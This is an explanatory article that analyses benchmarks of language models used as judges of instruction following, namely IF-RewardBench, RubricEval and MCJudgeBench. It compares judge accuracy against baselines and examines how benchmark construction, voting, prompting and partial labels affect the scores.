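|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.865 | 0.455 | 0.356 |
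| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.854 | 0.393 | 0.308 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.751 | 0.297 | 0.089 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.848 | 0.282 | 0.230 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| Always satisfied (calculated) | about 0.85 | 0 | 0 by convention |

The F1 scores on satisfied constraints look respectable until one calculates what the always-satisfied baseline would get. The reference labels call 74.6% of the constraints satisfied. A rule that always answers "satisfied" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.746, so its F1 is

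$$\frac{2 \times 0.746}{1 + 0.746} = 0.85$$

Half of the 14 judges score no higher than the 0.85 baseline. The comparison is rough because the researchers calculated F1 separately for each instruction and then averaged the results. Averaging would put the baseline somewhat below 0.85, since instructions with many violations lower the average more than instructions with few raise it. Still, Qwen-3-8B's score of 0.848 is not evidence of skill, and its violation F1 of 0.282 is much more informative.

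The calculation used for EvalJudge gives a rough estimate of the share of violations each judge caught, assuming the averages came from a single pool of verdicts. By this estimate, people caught about two thirds of the violations, Gemini-3-Pro 60%, GPT-5.1 54%, GLM-4.6 43% and Qwen-3-8B 19%.

People also fell some way short of matching the reference perfectly. Part of the difference is probably real disagreement over what a constraint requires, and part may be miscounting, because code labeled a quarter of the instructions while people had to count for themselves. Gemini-3-Pro came closest to the human scores in longer conversations, with a violation F1 of 0.688 against 0.710 for people. The gap was wider on single requests, where people did best (0.693 against 0.782).

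The gap between Gemini-3-Pro and humans is larger in ranking, where Gemini-3-Pro has a tau of 0.609 and humans have 0.755. For a judge that never ties two responses, those scores correspond to ordering about 80% and 88% of the pairs correctly.

A judge's violation F1 does not always predict its tau. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B have nearly the same violation F1, but Qwen's tau is more than twice as high. Llama's F1 on satisfied constraints is far below the baseline, which means it wrongly flagged many of them as violated. These false alarms distort the ranking unless they fall equally on both responses in a pair.

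### Size, thinking and repeated votes

Wen and colleagues call model size a key driver of performance, and larger models did score higher within every family.

| Family | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Violation F1 | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 7B | 72B | 0.151 → 0.251 | 0.094 → 0.181 |
| Qwen-3 | 8B | 32B | 0.282 → 0.336 | 0.230 → 0.285 |
| Llama | 3.1, 8B | 3.3, 70B | 0.297 → 0.335 | 0.089 → 0.238 |
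| GLM | 4.5-Air, 106B | 4.6, 360B | 0.393 → 0.531 | 0.308 → 0.422 |

The B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Only the Qwen pairs contain models of the same generation. The larger Llama and GLM models are also newer, so we can't attribute their gains to size alone.

Generation and training seem to matter at least as much as size. Qwen-3-8B beat Qwen-2.5-72B on both measures with a ninth of the parameters. QwQ-32B, which was trained specifically for reasoning, had a violation F1 of 0.455, while Qwen-3-32B, a model of the same size from the same company, had 0.336. QwQ-32B also beat GLM-4.5-Air, which is more than three times as large. GPT-5-mini did slightly better than GPT-5.1 at detecting violations.

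Part of the newer models' advantage comes from their thinking modes. When IF-RewardBench repeated the ranking test with thinking switched off, GLM-4.6's tau fell from 0.422 to 0.284, while Qwen-3-32B's fell only from 0.285 to 0.253. The prompt requires a written explanation before each verdict in either case, so the test shows what thinking adds to those explanations rather than the full effect of reasoning. It is a cleaner test than the comparison of prompts by Ferraz and colleagues because the instructions stay the same.

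Another way to spend more computation is to run the same judge several times and take the majority verdict.

| Judge | One run | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6, tau | 0.422 | 0.460 | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0.480 |
| Qwen-3-32B, tau | 0.285 | 0.298 | 0.296 | 0.298 | 0.294 |

Using five votes improved GLM-4.6's performance by 15% but took five times the compute, and more votes didn't improve it further. Even with voting, GLM-4.6 performed worse than a single run of GPT-5-mini. Voting barely improved Qwen-3-32B.

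The gains from voting run out because voting reinforces a judge's usual verdict. If a judge flags a violation in 70% of its runs, a majority of five independent runs will flag it 84% of the time, but if it flags the violation in only 40% of its runs, that figure falls to 32%. Voting therefore removes occasional mistakes but makes habitual ones more consistent, so a weak judge whose misses are mostly habitual has little to gain. Qwen-3-32B may be such a judge, but we would need its violation F1 under voting to confirm this.

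### Which constraints judges get wrong

Wen and colleagues compared constraint types using the Matthews coefficient. Judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints, such as a 15-line poem or JSON output. They did worst on style constraints, such as writing in the manner of magical realism, and on situation constraints, which set a scene or a role, such as writing as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. The gap between judges' and people's performance was also largest for these two types.

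This may seem surprising after GPT-4's trouble with counting a 20-character string, but numerical constraints at least have a clear standard, and a judge with a thinking mode can count step by step. They are only easier than the other types of constraint, so judges may still miscount. A program would count reliably with very little computation.

The prompt may even have put judges at a disadvantage on some numerical constraints. If an instruction asks for "X words" or "around X words", the prompt tells the judge to accept anything from 90% to 110% of the target. The printed guideline for human annotators has no such allowance and tells them to fail a response for any error, although the accompanying worked examples may have addressed this. If they didn't, a judge that followed its prompt and passed a 54-word answer to a 50-word request could disagree with the reference.

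The researchers suggest that a yes/no verdict may be too crude for style and situation constraints because they require an understanding of social context. That is plausible, but vague labels can't be the whole explanation. If the labels were close to arbitrary, a second group of people would also have matched them poorly, but people had their largest lead over the judges on these constraints. The annotators may share tastes that the models lack, since most were students or graduates of top universities and all followed one guideline. It is unclear whether other readers would agree with them.

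Judges did better on constraints that stand alone, or that simply apply together, than on chains and conditions. A chain sets several tasks in sequence, such as giving the year of the *Mona Lisa*, then its background, then its influence. A conditional constraint might ask for a description in English if a painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The judge must first work out which branch applies, and a mistake there can invalidate the rest of its check. Judges also ranked responses less accurately as the number of constraints grew, and in conversations of four or more turns.

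### Why better responses are harder to judge

Wen and colleagues sorted the 16 models that wrote the responses into four groups, from small open models to proprietary ones, and found that judges ranked the stronger models' responses less accurately. They suggest this is because these responses are better and vary less in quality.

A simplified example shows why less variation would hurt. Suppose a judge catches 40% of violations, raises no false alarms, and compares a response that meets every constraint with one that breaks some. It orders the pair correctly if it catches at least one violation.

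| Constraints that the worse response breaks | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 78% |

The judge detects violations equally well in all three rows, and its ranking gets worse only because the responses are more alike. A poor response gives the judge several chances to notice that it is worse. But two responses from a strong model may differ on only one constraint, so missing that one violation produces a tie.

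The remaining violations are probably also subtler, since a strong model rarely ignores a constraint altogether. For example, it may keep to a required tone for nine paragraphs and lose it in the tenth. If the violations are subtler, the judge's recall would fall too.

The way the benchmark selects instructions may exaggerate the effect. An instruction stays in the set only if at least one of its responses clearly outranks another. If a strong model meets every constraint in all eight responses, the instruction drops out, so the instructions that remain for strong models are probably the difficult ones. The proprietary models account for 107 instructions in the final set and the four smallest models for 327, which fits this explanation. Judges may therefore struggle with the stronger group partly because its instructions are harder. Comparing strong and weak models' responses to the same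 instructions would separate the effect of instruction difficulty from that of model strength, but each instruction has responses from only one model.

The results are very different when the violations are deliberate. For *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, researchers paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 write two answers to each, one that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. All four judges tested, including GLM-4.7 and two large Qwen3 models, were better at detecting violations than at confirming compliance. A model told to break a constraint will usually break it plainly, whereas most of the violations in IF-RewardBench are failed attempts to comply.

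The labels may also have contributed. *SEQUOR* labels each answer by what its writer was told to do, and checks only some of the answers by hand. If a writer tried to satisfy a constraint and failed, a judge that detected the failure would get no credit for it. So a high detection rate on deliberate violations is a poor guide to how many accidental ones a judge will catch.

### Judging without the list

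In a separate test, judges compared the responses two at a time without a list of constraints, and the researchers used the results to rank the responses by Elo score, a rating method used in chess. Every general model ranked the responses less accurately than it had with the list. Gemini-3-Flash's tau fell from 0.572 to 0.513, GLM-4.6's from 0.422 to 0.270, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.238 to 0.054. The best of the eight reward models reached only 0.133. Wen and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of finding all the constraints in a complex instruction.

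Some judges also preferred the wrong constraints. Fifty instructions come from a benchmark in which the system prompt and the user often contradict each other. In one, the system prompt requires exactly three bullets, and the user then asks for a blog post with exactly five. The system prompt takes priority under the benchmark's rule, but Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-mini and GLM-4.6 all chose the response with five bullets. On these fifty, 14 of the 16 judges tested had a negative tau, which is worse than guessing, and GLM-4.6 scored −0.568. A judge that is given a list of the valid requirements doesn't have to decide which instruction takes priority.

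A judge that ranks responses much better may pick only slightly better ones. IF-RewardBench also had 15 judges pick the best of eight responses that a model wrote to each of 300 new instructions. When the judges assessed each constraint separately, Gemini-3-Flash's picks satisfied 85.1% of their constraints and Qwen-2.5-7B's satisfied 80.7%, although Gemini-3-Flash's tau was six times as high.

Eight of the 12 general models picked better responses by comparing pairs than by checking the list, even though their tau was higher with the list. GPT-5-mini's choices satisfied 85.7% of the constraints with pairwise comparison and 83.8% with the list. Ties may explain the difference. A judge that misses violations will often give several responses a perfect score, and the researchers averaged the quality of all the tied responses. Pairwise comparison rarely produces a tie for first place, so even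 a slight preference for the better response counts. Someone who needs only one good response could therefore use the list first and settle ties by comparing pairs, although the study did not test this.

### Judges since March 2026

The strongest judges in the table date from late 2025, and developers have since released better models. *Skill-RM* (2026) includes a later run on IF-RewardBench, which tests the open model Qwen3.5-27B and a judge that follows a prepared evaluation procedure. The run measures only how well they rank whole responses, so it doesn't update the figures for detecting violations.

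The team behind the benchmark has also trained its own judge. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) report that it outperforms Gemini-3-Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini at lower cost. This is the developers' claim about evaluation in general, not a score on IF-RewardBench. The 2025 preprint mentions a limitation in the training data. The team used rules to verify judgments on length constraints, but not on all the other constraints that code could check, such as keywords and structural formats. On those constraints, the judge may have learned from verdicts that no program had checked.

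## RubricEval: constraints on which judges disagree with one another

People labelled the responses to about three quarters of the instructions in IF-RewardBench, but labelling by hand is slow and expensive. For RubricEval, published in March 2026, Pan and colleagues used models to label the responses and kept only constraints on which four strong judges had disagreed. Judges therefore score much lower on RubricEval than they would on ordinary responses, and their scores depend on which models did the labelling.

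### From 20,685 constraints to 3,486

RubricEval took 4,273 instructions with 20,685 constraints from six existing benchmarks. It sorted the instructions into four categories: "constrained" (single requests with several constraints), "compositional" (requests with chains or conditions), "multi-turn" (conversations) and "system" (requests with a system prompt). Nearly two thirds of the constraints in the finished set come from one source, AdvancedIF. For each instruction, one of nine open models, chosen at random, wrote the response. The violations are therefore real failures, but mostly those of fairly small models, since the nine range from 4 to 70 billion parameters.

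The labelling had three stages.

1. Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each graded an instruction's whole list of constraints in one call. The researchers discarded every constraint on which all four agreed.
2. The same four judges graded each remaining constraint in a separate call and gave reasons. If they now agreed, their verdict became the reference label and the constraint joined the Easy set, which has 2,034 constraints.
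3. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' reasons on the constraints still in dispute, and each gave its own verdict. If the two agreed, the constraint joined the Hard set, which has 1,452. The researchers discarded the rest.

If all four judges agree in the first stage that a response to the water-bottle request has three bullets and avoids "durable", both constraints drop out. If they disagree about the 50-word limit but reach the same verdict when each checks it separately, that constraint goes into the Easy set. If they still disagree about whether the response explains why steel suits long walks, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 decide. Constraints in the Easy set are only relatively easy, because the judges disagreed about each of them in the first stage.

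This procedure can't catch mistakes that all four judges share. In the first stage, a shared mistake removes the constraint from the benchmark. In the second, the mistake becomes the label, so a judge that answers correctly is marked wrong.

Such mistakes are more common than four separate opinions would suggest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority answer of 100 people as the reference. On the items where all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same individual accuracy would almost never be wrong together. A standard formula converts $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

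$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.5 for a panel of ten open models. At Kohli's correlation, a panel of four would be worth about 1.8 independent judges.

Nobody has measured this correlation for the four judges behind RubricEval, and it may be lower for clear-cut constraints than for sentence meanings, on which people often disagree too. But the problem persists in newer models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on criteria that people had rated on scales. On all seven sets of ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people, although noise in the human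 ratings could produce the same pattern.

### How well the labels match people

Pan and colleagues developed the procedure on a separate set of 506 cases with human labels. Half are real responses, each paired with a constraint on which four judges had disagreed. Two annotators labelled these independently and settled their differences through discussion. For the other half, the researchers had GPT-4.1 make the smallest edit to each real response that would reverse its label, and the annotators checked that the edit had worked.

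| Verdicts compared with human labels | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Four judges, where all agreed | 96.6% | 0.93 |
| Majority vote of the four, disputed cases | 69.5% | 0.39 |
| o3 alone, disputed cases | 79.9% | 0.60 |
| o3 and DeepSeek-R1 as arbiters, disputed cases | 85.4% | 0.69 |
| Finished labels, 160 constraints from RubricEval | 85.0% | 0.70 |

The majority vote did badly because at least one judge is wrong on every disputed case. Arbitration looks clearly better, but its score is probably not directly comparable with that of o3 alone. The arbiters give no label when they disagree, so their 85.4% presumably leaves out the hardest cases, while o3 alone had to label all of them. RubricEval also used the 506 cases to choose among labelling strategies, which tends to make the winner look a little better than it is.

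The last row is the only check on the finished benchmark, and it is less reassuring than the rows above it. If the 160 constraints were split between Easy and Hard in the same proportion as the whole set, and the labels were as good as on the 506 cases, people should have agreed with about 92% of the labels. They agreed with 85% (95% confidence interval about 79% to 90%). The edited responses may explain the shortfall, because RubricEval contains none. Deliberate violations are easier to detect, as in SEQUOR, so the four judges probably agreed on many of the edited cases and were right.

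The sample doesn't show which set has the weaker labels. If the Easy labels matched people's judgments 96.6% of the time, the 85% overall figure implies that the Hard labels matched only about 69% of the time. That estimate is rough, since only about 67 of the 160 constraints would be Hard. Some of the mismatches may also be the annotators' mistakes, and Pan and colleagues consider the models' label more objective in some cases. Still, errors in the labels could easily explain small differences between judges on Hard.

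### Scores on Easy and Hard

Each judge received one constraint at a time and had to give a reason before its verdict. The table gives balanced accuracy as published in March 2026. The researchers tested four judges on both sets and the others on one.

| Judge | Easy | Hard | Part in the labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8% | Arbiter |
| Gemini-3-Pro | – | 83.0% | None |
| Gemini-3-Flash | – | 79.9% | None |
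| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 73.6% | Arbiter |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% | None |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% | None |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 63.1% | One of the four judges |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | – | 59.2% | One of the four (experimental version) |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% | One of the four judges |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.9% | – | None |
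| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | – | None |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4% | – | None |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.6% | – | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | – | None |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | – | None |

Model size had a similar effect on Easy as on IF-RewardBench. The larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models did much better than the smaller ones, but Qwen3-8B beat Qwen2.5-32B, which has four times as many parameters. QwQ-32B, which was well ahead of Qwen3-8B on IF-RewardBench, was slightly behind it on Easy.

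GPT-4o's fall from 84.4% to 56.0% is the most striking result, because many benchmarks use GPT-4o as their judge. The overall score is an unweighted average of the four instruction categories, so GPT-4o's 68.0% on compositional instructions raises its average to 56.0%, even though that category supplies only 110 of the 1,452 Hard constraints. On the constrained and system categories, which together supply 911, it scored 48.5% and 49.5%, no better than guessing.

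Qwen3-235B and o3-mini have identical scores, to two decimals, on two measures in the system category of Hard. One of the entries may be a copying error, in which case that judge's overall score is also slightly wrong.

### Why the Hard scores are not error rates

GPT-4o is probably wrong much less often on ordinary responses than on the Hard set, where it errs nearly half the time. Only 17% of the original constraints survived filtering into the Easy or Hard set, and only 7% reached Hard. Suppose a judge is right on 56% of the Hard constraints, 84% of the Easy ones and 97% of the rest. It would then be right on about 93% of the original pool. The 97% is an assumption, since nobody scored the judges on the discarded constraints.

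The filtering also affects judges unequally. The four judges disagreed about every Hard constraint, so at least one was right and at least one was wrong each time. Their average accuracy on Hard in the labelling run therefore had to be between 25% and 75%, regardless of their ability. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 59% in a later test. Gemini-3-Pro's score had no such limit. Its 27-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 may reflect a real difference in ability, but part of it comes from how the set was built.

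Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found similar effects in tests of language understanding. They removed the items that were easy for one model and scored 18 models on the rest. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on one test, but none scored above 45% after the researchers filtered it with their strongest model. Models built on the same base as the filtering model lost the most, and the ranking of the others became unstable. Human annotators also disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining items. RubricEval is partly protected against that last problem because it excludes constraints on which the arbiters disagreed.

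By contrast, the test favors the arbiters, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every Hard label is the verdict both gave after reading the other judges' reasons. When o3 was later tested as a judge, without those reasons, it got a point whenever it repeated its earlier verdict, even if that verdict was wrong. The procedure had also removed the constraints on which DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with it. o3's score of 84.8% therefore partly measures its consistency with its own earlier verdicts.

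It is hard to tell how much this helped. DeepSeek-R1 had the same advantage and still scored below gpt-oss-120b, which had no part in the labelling. Gemini-3-Pro is the better guide to what a strong judge can do on these constraints. It came within two points of o3 on balanced accuracy and was slightly ahead on macro-F1 (79.5 against 79.1). It was also the best judge on IF-RewardBench, where most of the labels came from people.

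### One call per constraint, with and without reasoning

Pan and colleagues used a sample of both sets to compare judging the whole list at once with judging one item at a time, each with and without reasoning. They tested all four combinations with two judges, whereas Ferraz and colleagues had tested only some of them in 2024. The table gives the judges' balanced accuracy.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1, all | GPT-4.1, Easy | GPT-4.1, Hard | Qwen2.5-32B, all | Qwen2.5-32B, Easy | Qwen2.5-32B, Hard |
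|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 63.4% | 69.1% | 50.5% | 61.0% | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| Whole list, with reasoning | 70.4% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 57.6% |
| One at a time | 75.5% | 86.5% | 56.0% | 69.0% | 79.7% | 51.0% |
| One at a time, with reasoning | 82.2% | 95.7% | 63.2% | 77.4% | 88.0% | 62.8% |

Both changes helped, and their effects roughly add up. Separate calls raised GPT-4.1's overall score by about 12 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by about 8, whether or not the judge reasoned. Reasoning added 7 to 9 points with or without separate calls. The researchers suggest that a judge with a long list is more likely to overlook a constraint, and that writing out a reason makes it look for evidence in the response.

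Separate calls helped much more in some categories than in others. With reasoning, they raised GPT-4.1 from 57.9% to 83.5% on conversations, but only from 79.7% to 81.5% on instructions with a system prompt.

It is also probably exaggerated, because the labelling procedure used the same two ways of judging. The Easy set consists of constraints on which the four judges disagreed when they had the whole list but agreed when they had one constraint at a time. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so every Easy label matches the verdict it gave in a separate call with reasons. Its 95.7% therefore largely measures how often it repeats its own verdict.

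Hard is a fairer test in this respect, because the four judges had disagreed under both methods. Separate calls improved scores much less there, by 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen2.5-32B, both with reasoning. In Pan and colleagues' detailed results, whole-list judging did better in 4 of the 16 comparisons on Hard, which contradicts their statement that separate calls do better in every instruction category and on both sets. GPT-4.1 with reasoning, for example, scored 67.4% on the system category with the whole list and 63.2% with separate calls.

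The case for using reasoning is stronger. Reasoning raised scores on Hard by 7 to 12 points for both judges under both methods, and no combination scored above 56% without it.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods on 5,003 verdicts that were not selected for disagreement between judges. In September 2026, they had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge nine sets of human-labelled criteria with each method. Accuracy differed significantly between the methods in only 4 of the 27 combinations of judge and set. Most of these criteria ask for a rating of an essay or a conversation, so the result may not fully apply to constraints such as word limits. The judges were also newer than GPT-4.1. Still, the result suggests that separate calls produce large gains only with older judges or in disputed cases.

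In the same test, using separate calls took almost five times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Most of the cost came from the text the judge generated, and under either method it has to write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion. A developer who is unsure which method to use can therefore try both on a small sample with human labels without spending much.

### How the choice of judge changes a model's score

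In another experiment, Pan and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge changes a benchmark result. They had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 grade the same responses by Qwen2.5-7B to instructions from CFBench, a Chinese benchmark of requests with constraints. With whole-list judging and no reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B satisfied 80% of its constraints according to GPT-4o but 55% according to GPT-5.1.

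Ordinary leniency can produce a gap this large. A judge that misses half the violations and raises no false alarms turns a true score of 60% into 80%. If one paper grades with GPT-4o and another with GPT-5.1, the difference between their scores may reflect the judges more than the models.

With separate calls and reasoning, the three scores lay between 62% and 74%, which narrowed the gap to 12 points. The most generous judge's score fell and the strictest judge's rose, so the prompt did not make every judge harsher. This part of the study has no reference labels, so the scores alone can't show whether the judges all became more accurate or started to share mistakes. The gains on Hard make greater accuracy the more likely explanation, at least for reasoning. Even the smaller gap could easily exceed the difference between two competing models.

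### Accuracy by constraint type

GPT-5.1 sorted RubricEval's constraints into 13 types, and the researchers report how often four judges matched the labels on each type. The table shows nine of the types. The figures are plain accuracy rather than balanced accuracy.

| Type | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity limits | 68.7% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 86.6% |
| Ordering | 61.3% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 94.7% |
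| Format and structure | 66.8% | 84.9% | 75.9% | 86.1% |
| Content to include | 72.3% | 80.6% | 77.1% | 86.8% |
| Content to exclude | 71.4% | 83.9% | 80.4% | 87.8% |
| Task completion | 66.3% | 72.4% | 73.5% | 86.6% |
| Style and tone | 79.0% | 79.0% | 79.4% | 87.0% |
| Coherence across turns | 75.6% | 74.2% | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Role or persona | 72.0% | 77.6% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| All 13 types | 71.2% | 81.4% | 77.5% | 86.2% |

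Different judges have the most trouble with different types of constraint. GPT-4o did worst on ordering, such as listing books from oldest to newest, the type on which o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b did best. o3-mini beat GPT-4o by 28 points on ordering, 20 on quantity limits and 18 on format. The two were level on tone, and GPT-4o was slightly ahead on coherence across turns. Both wrote a reason before each verdict, but o3-mini also has a built-in thinking mode, which seems to help most when a constraint requires counting or comparing items one by one.

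These numbers do not measure how well judges count words. In RubricEval's example of a quantity limit, the judge must decide whether each explanation in a response cites at least three of the clues, so it has to recognise the clues before counting them. In its example of a format constraint, the judge must decide whether a text looks like the script of a travel video, which no program could settle either.

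Pan and colleagues name format and persona as the two types that were difficult for all four judges. They compare each type with related ones, so they count format as difficult for o3-mini because it did even better on ordering and quantity. But o3-mini was 3.5 points more accurate on format than it was overall, and gpt-oss-120b was about as accurate on format as it was overall. The claim holds up better for persona, on which three of the four judges were between 4 and 6 points below their overall accuracy. One persona constraint is that the response should fit a painfully shy eleven-year-old girl. Wen and colleagues, who used labels from people, also found that judges struggled with roles, so the persona result is less likely to be peculiar to RubricEval.

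Plain accuracy also depends on the share of violations, which the published results do not give for each type. The mix of Easy and Hard constraints may also differ between types. Comparing judges within a row is therefore safer than comparing scores across rows.

With that caution, the judges show no consistent weakness on negative constraints. Three of the four were 1 to 3 points more accurate on content that a response must leave out than on content it must include, and GPT-4o was 1 point less accurate. All of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Ferraz and colleagues observed that models struggle to obey negations when they write, but checking whether a response obeyed one appears no harder than checking whether it included what the user asked for.

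## MCJudgeBench: partly satisfied constraints and verdicts that change

IF-RewardBench and RubricEval require a yes or a no for every constraint, although a response sometimes meets only part of one. The painting course in InFoBench, which had a task for each day but no difficulty levels, counted as a failure. In May 2026, Lee and colleagues published MCJudgeBench, which has a third label, "partial", for such cases. They also measured how often a judge changes its verdict when it grades the same response again, or when the wording of the prompt or the response changes slightly.

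### Labels and rewordings

The 141 instructions and 653 constraints come from InFoBench and from ComplexBench, which contributed the longer requests. All are in English. Lee and colleagues generated every response with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, because a stronger one would have met nearly every constraint and left the judges few failures to detect. Human annotators labelled 555 constraints "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial". The share labelled "no" or "partial" is 8% on the easiest instructions and 24% on the most complex. As on IF-RewardBench, stronger models' responses would probably be harder to judge.

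One of the easy instructions asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response reads "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It gets a "yes" for having two sentences, a "yes" for grammar and a "no" for the banned letter, which appears in "near", "lone" and "tree". The ban covers the whole text, so a single "e" breaks it, though someone could argue for "partial" because the first sentence has none. The guideline reserves "partial" for clear evidence that a response meets some of a constraint but not all of it, which would fit the painting course better.

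To test stability, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rewrite the responses in two ways that should leave every label unchanged. A local paraphrase replaces words, so the sunlight "shimmers" on a "tranquil" pond. A structural reorganization moves text around, here by putting the fox before the pond. Annotators checked 282 rewrites and kept 201. Most of the rejected rewrites were of responses that couldn't be meaningfully changed, such as a floor plan drawn in text characters.

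The paraphrase in the example adds a violation because "shimmers" contains an "e", so both sentences now break the ban. The correct label is still "no", but a judge that had answered "partial" because the first sentence was clean would have good reason to change its verdict.

Three annotators independently labelled a tenth of the instructions, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.88. This is good evidence that they agreed on clear cases, but almost no evidence that they agreed on where "partial" begins, because the sample contained only about 65 constraints, and at the set's overall rate only about three of them would be "partial". Lee and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases are difficult.

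Some of the "no" labels also depend on counting a constraint as violated when the content it applies to is missing. One instruction asks for the age rating of a violent video game, followed by an unemotional explanation of at most 50 characters. The response gives only the rating. The annotators recorded three violations, one each for the missing explanation, its length and its tone. A judge could reasonably object that a missing explanation can't exceed 50 characters. The annotators' labels are consistent with the judges' prompt, which requires a "no" when something is missing, but one omission still accounts for three of the violations.

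### Less accurate than always answering "yes"

Lee and colleagues used whole-list judging and asked for labels without written explanations, so "reasoning" in the table means the model's built-in thinking mode. The bottom row is calculated from the label counts.

| Judge (May 2026) | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 0.858 | 0.598 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 0.855 | 0.518 |
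| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 0.836 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 0.853 | 0.529 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0.822 | 0.585 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0.848 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 0.821 | 0.607 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0.828 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 0.775 | 0.592 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0.809 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None available | 0.770 | 0.441 |
| Always satisfied | – | 0.850 | 0.31 |

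Eight of the 11 settings are less accurate than a baseline that marks every constraint satisfied, which gets 555 of 653 constraints right. The other three get two to five more right than the baseline. Lee and colleagues caution that one of these three, Qwen3.5-4B, may have been helped by belonging to the same family as the model that wrote the responses.

GPT-5.2 without reasoning made about 147 errors. Even if it mislabelled all 98 constraints that the annotators marked "no" or "partial", it must also have faulted about 49 that they marked as satisfied. If it labelled half of the 98 correctly, it faulted about 98 satisfied constraints. The scores don't show whether GPT-5.2 was too strict or the annotators were generous.

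All 11 settings do beat the baseline on macro-F1. The baseline's F1 is 0.92 (1110/1208) for "yes" and zero for the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning has the highest macro-F1. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks fifth, although it is the most accurate judge.

Macro-F1 is also distorted here, because the 33 "partial" constraints determine a third of the score. A judge that recognised every satisfied and every violated constraint but called all the partial ones satisfied would have an accuracy of 0.95 and a macro-F1 of only 0.66, barely above Sonnet 4.6's 0.637. A macro-F1 near 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that a judge misses 40% of violations. A few verdicts can also account for small differences between judges. If a judge uses the label "partial" 60 times, getting three more of them right raises its macro-F1 by about 0.02, which is the gap between Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2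 with reasoning.

### Why partly satisfied constraints pass

Across the judges that Lee and colleagues examined label by label, F1 was high for "yes", lower for "no" and by far the lowest for "partial". Most judges labelled partly satisfied constraints "yes" more often than "partial".

A likely reason is that when a constraint is partly satisfied, the judge can easily match the elements that are present, but notices a missing one only by going through everything the constraint requires. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge that overlooked some of the required fields for a table row and approved the row because it included the market, the study period and the main conclusion.

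Judges in other fields also accept too much. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on reasoning problems, and the three best judges made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong answers. In *OSReward* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and about two to one for the strongest judges.

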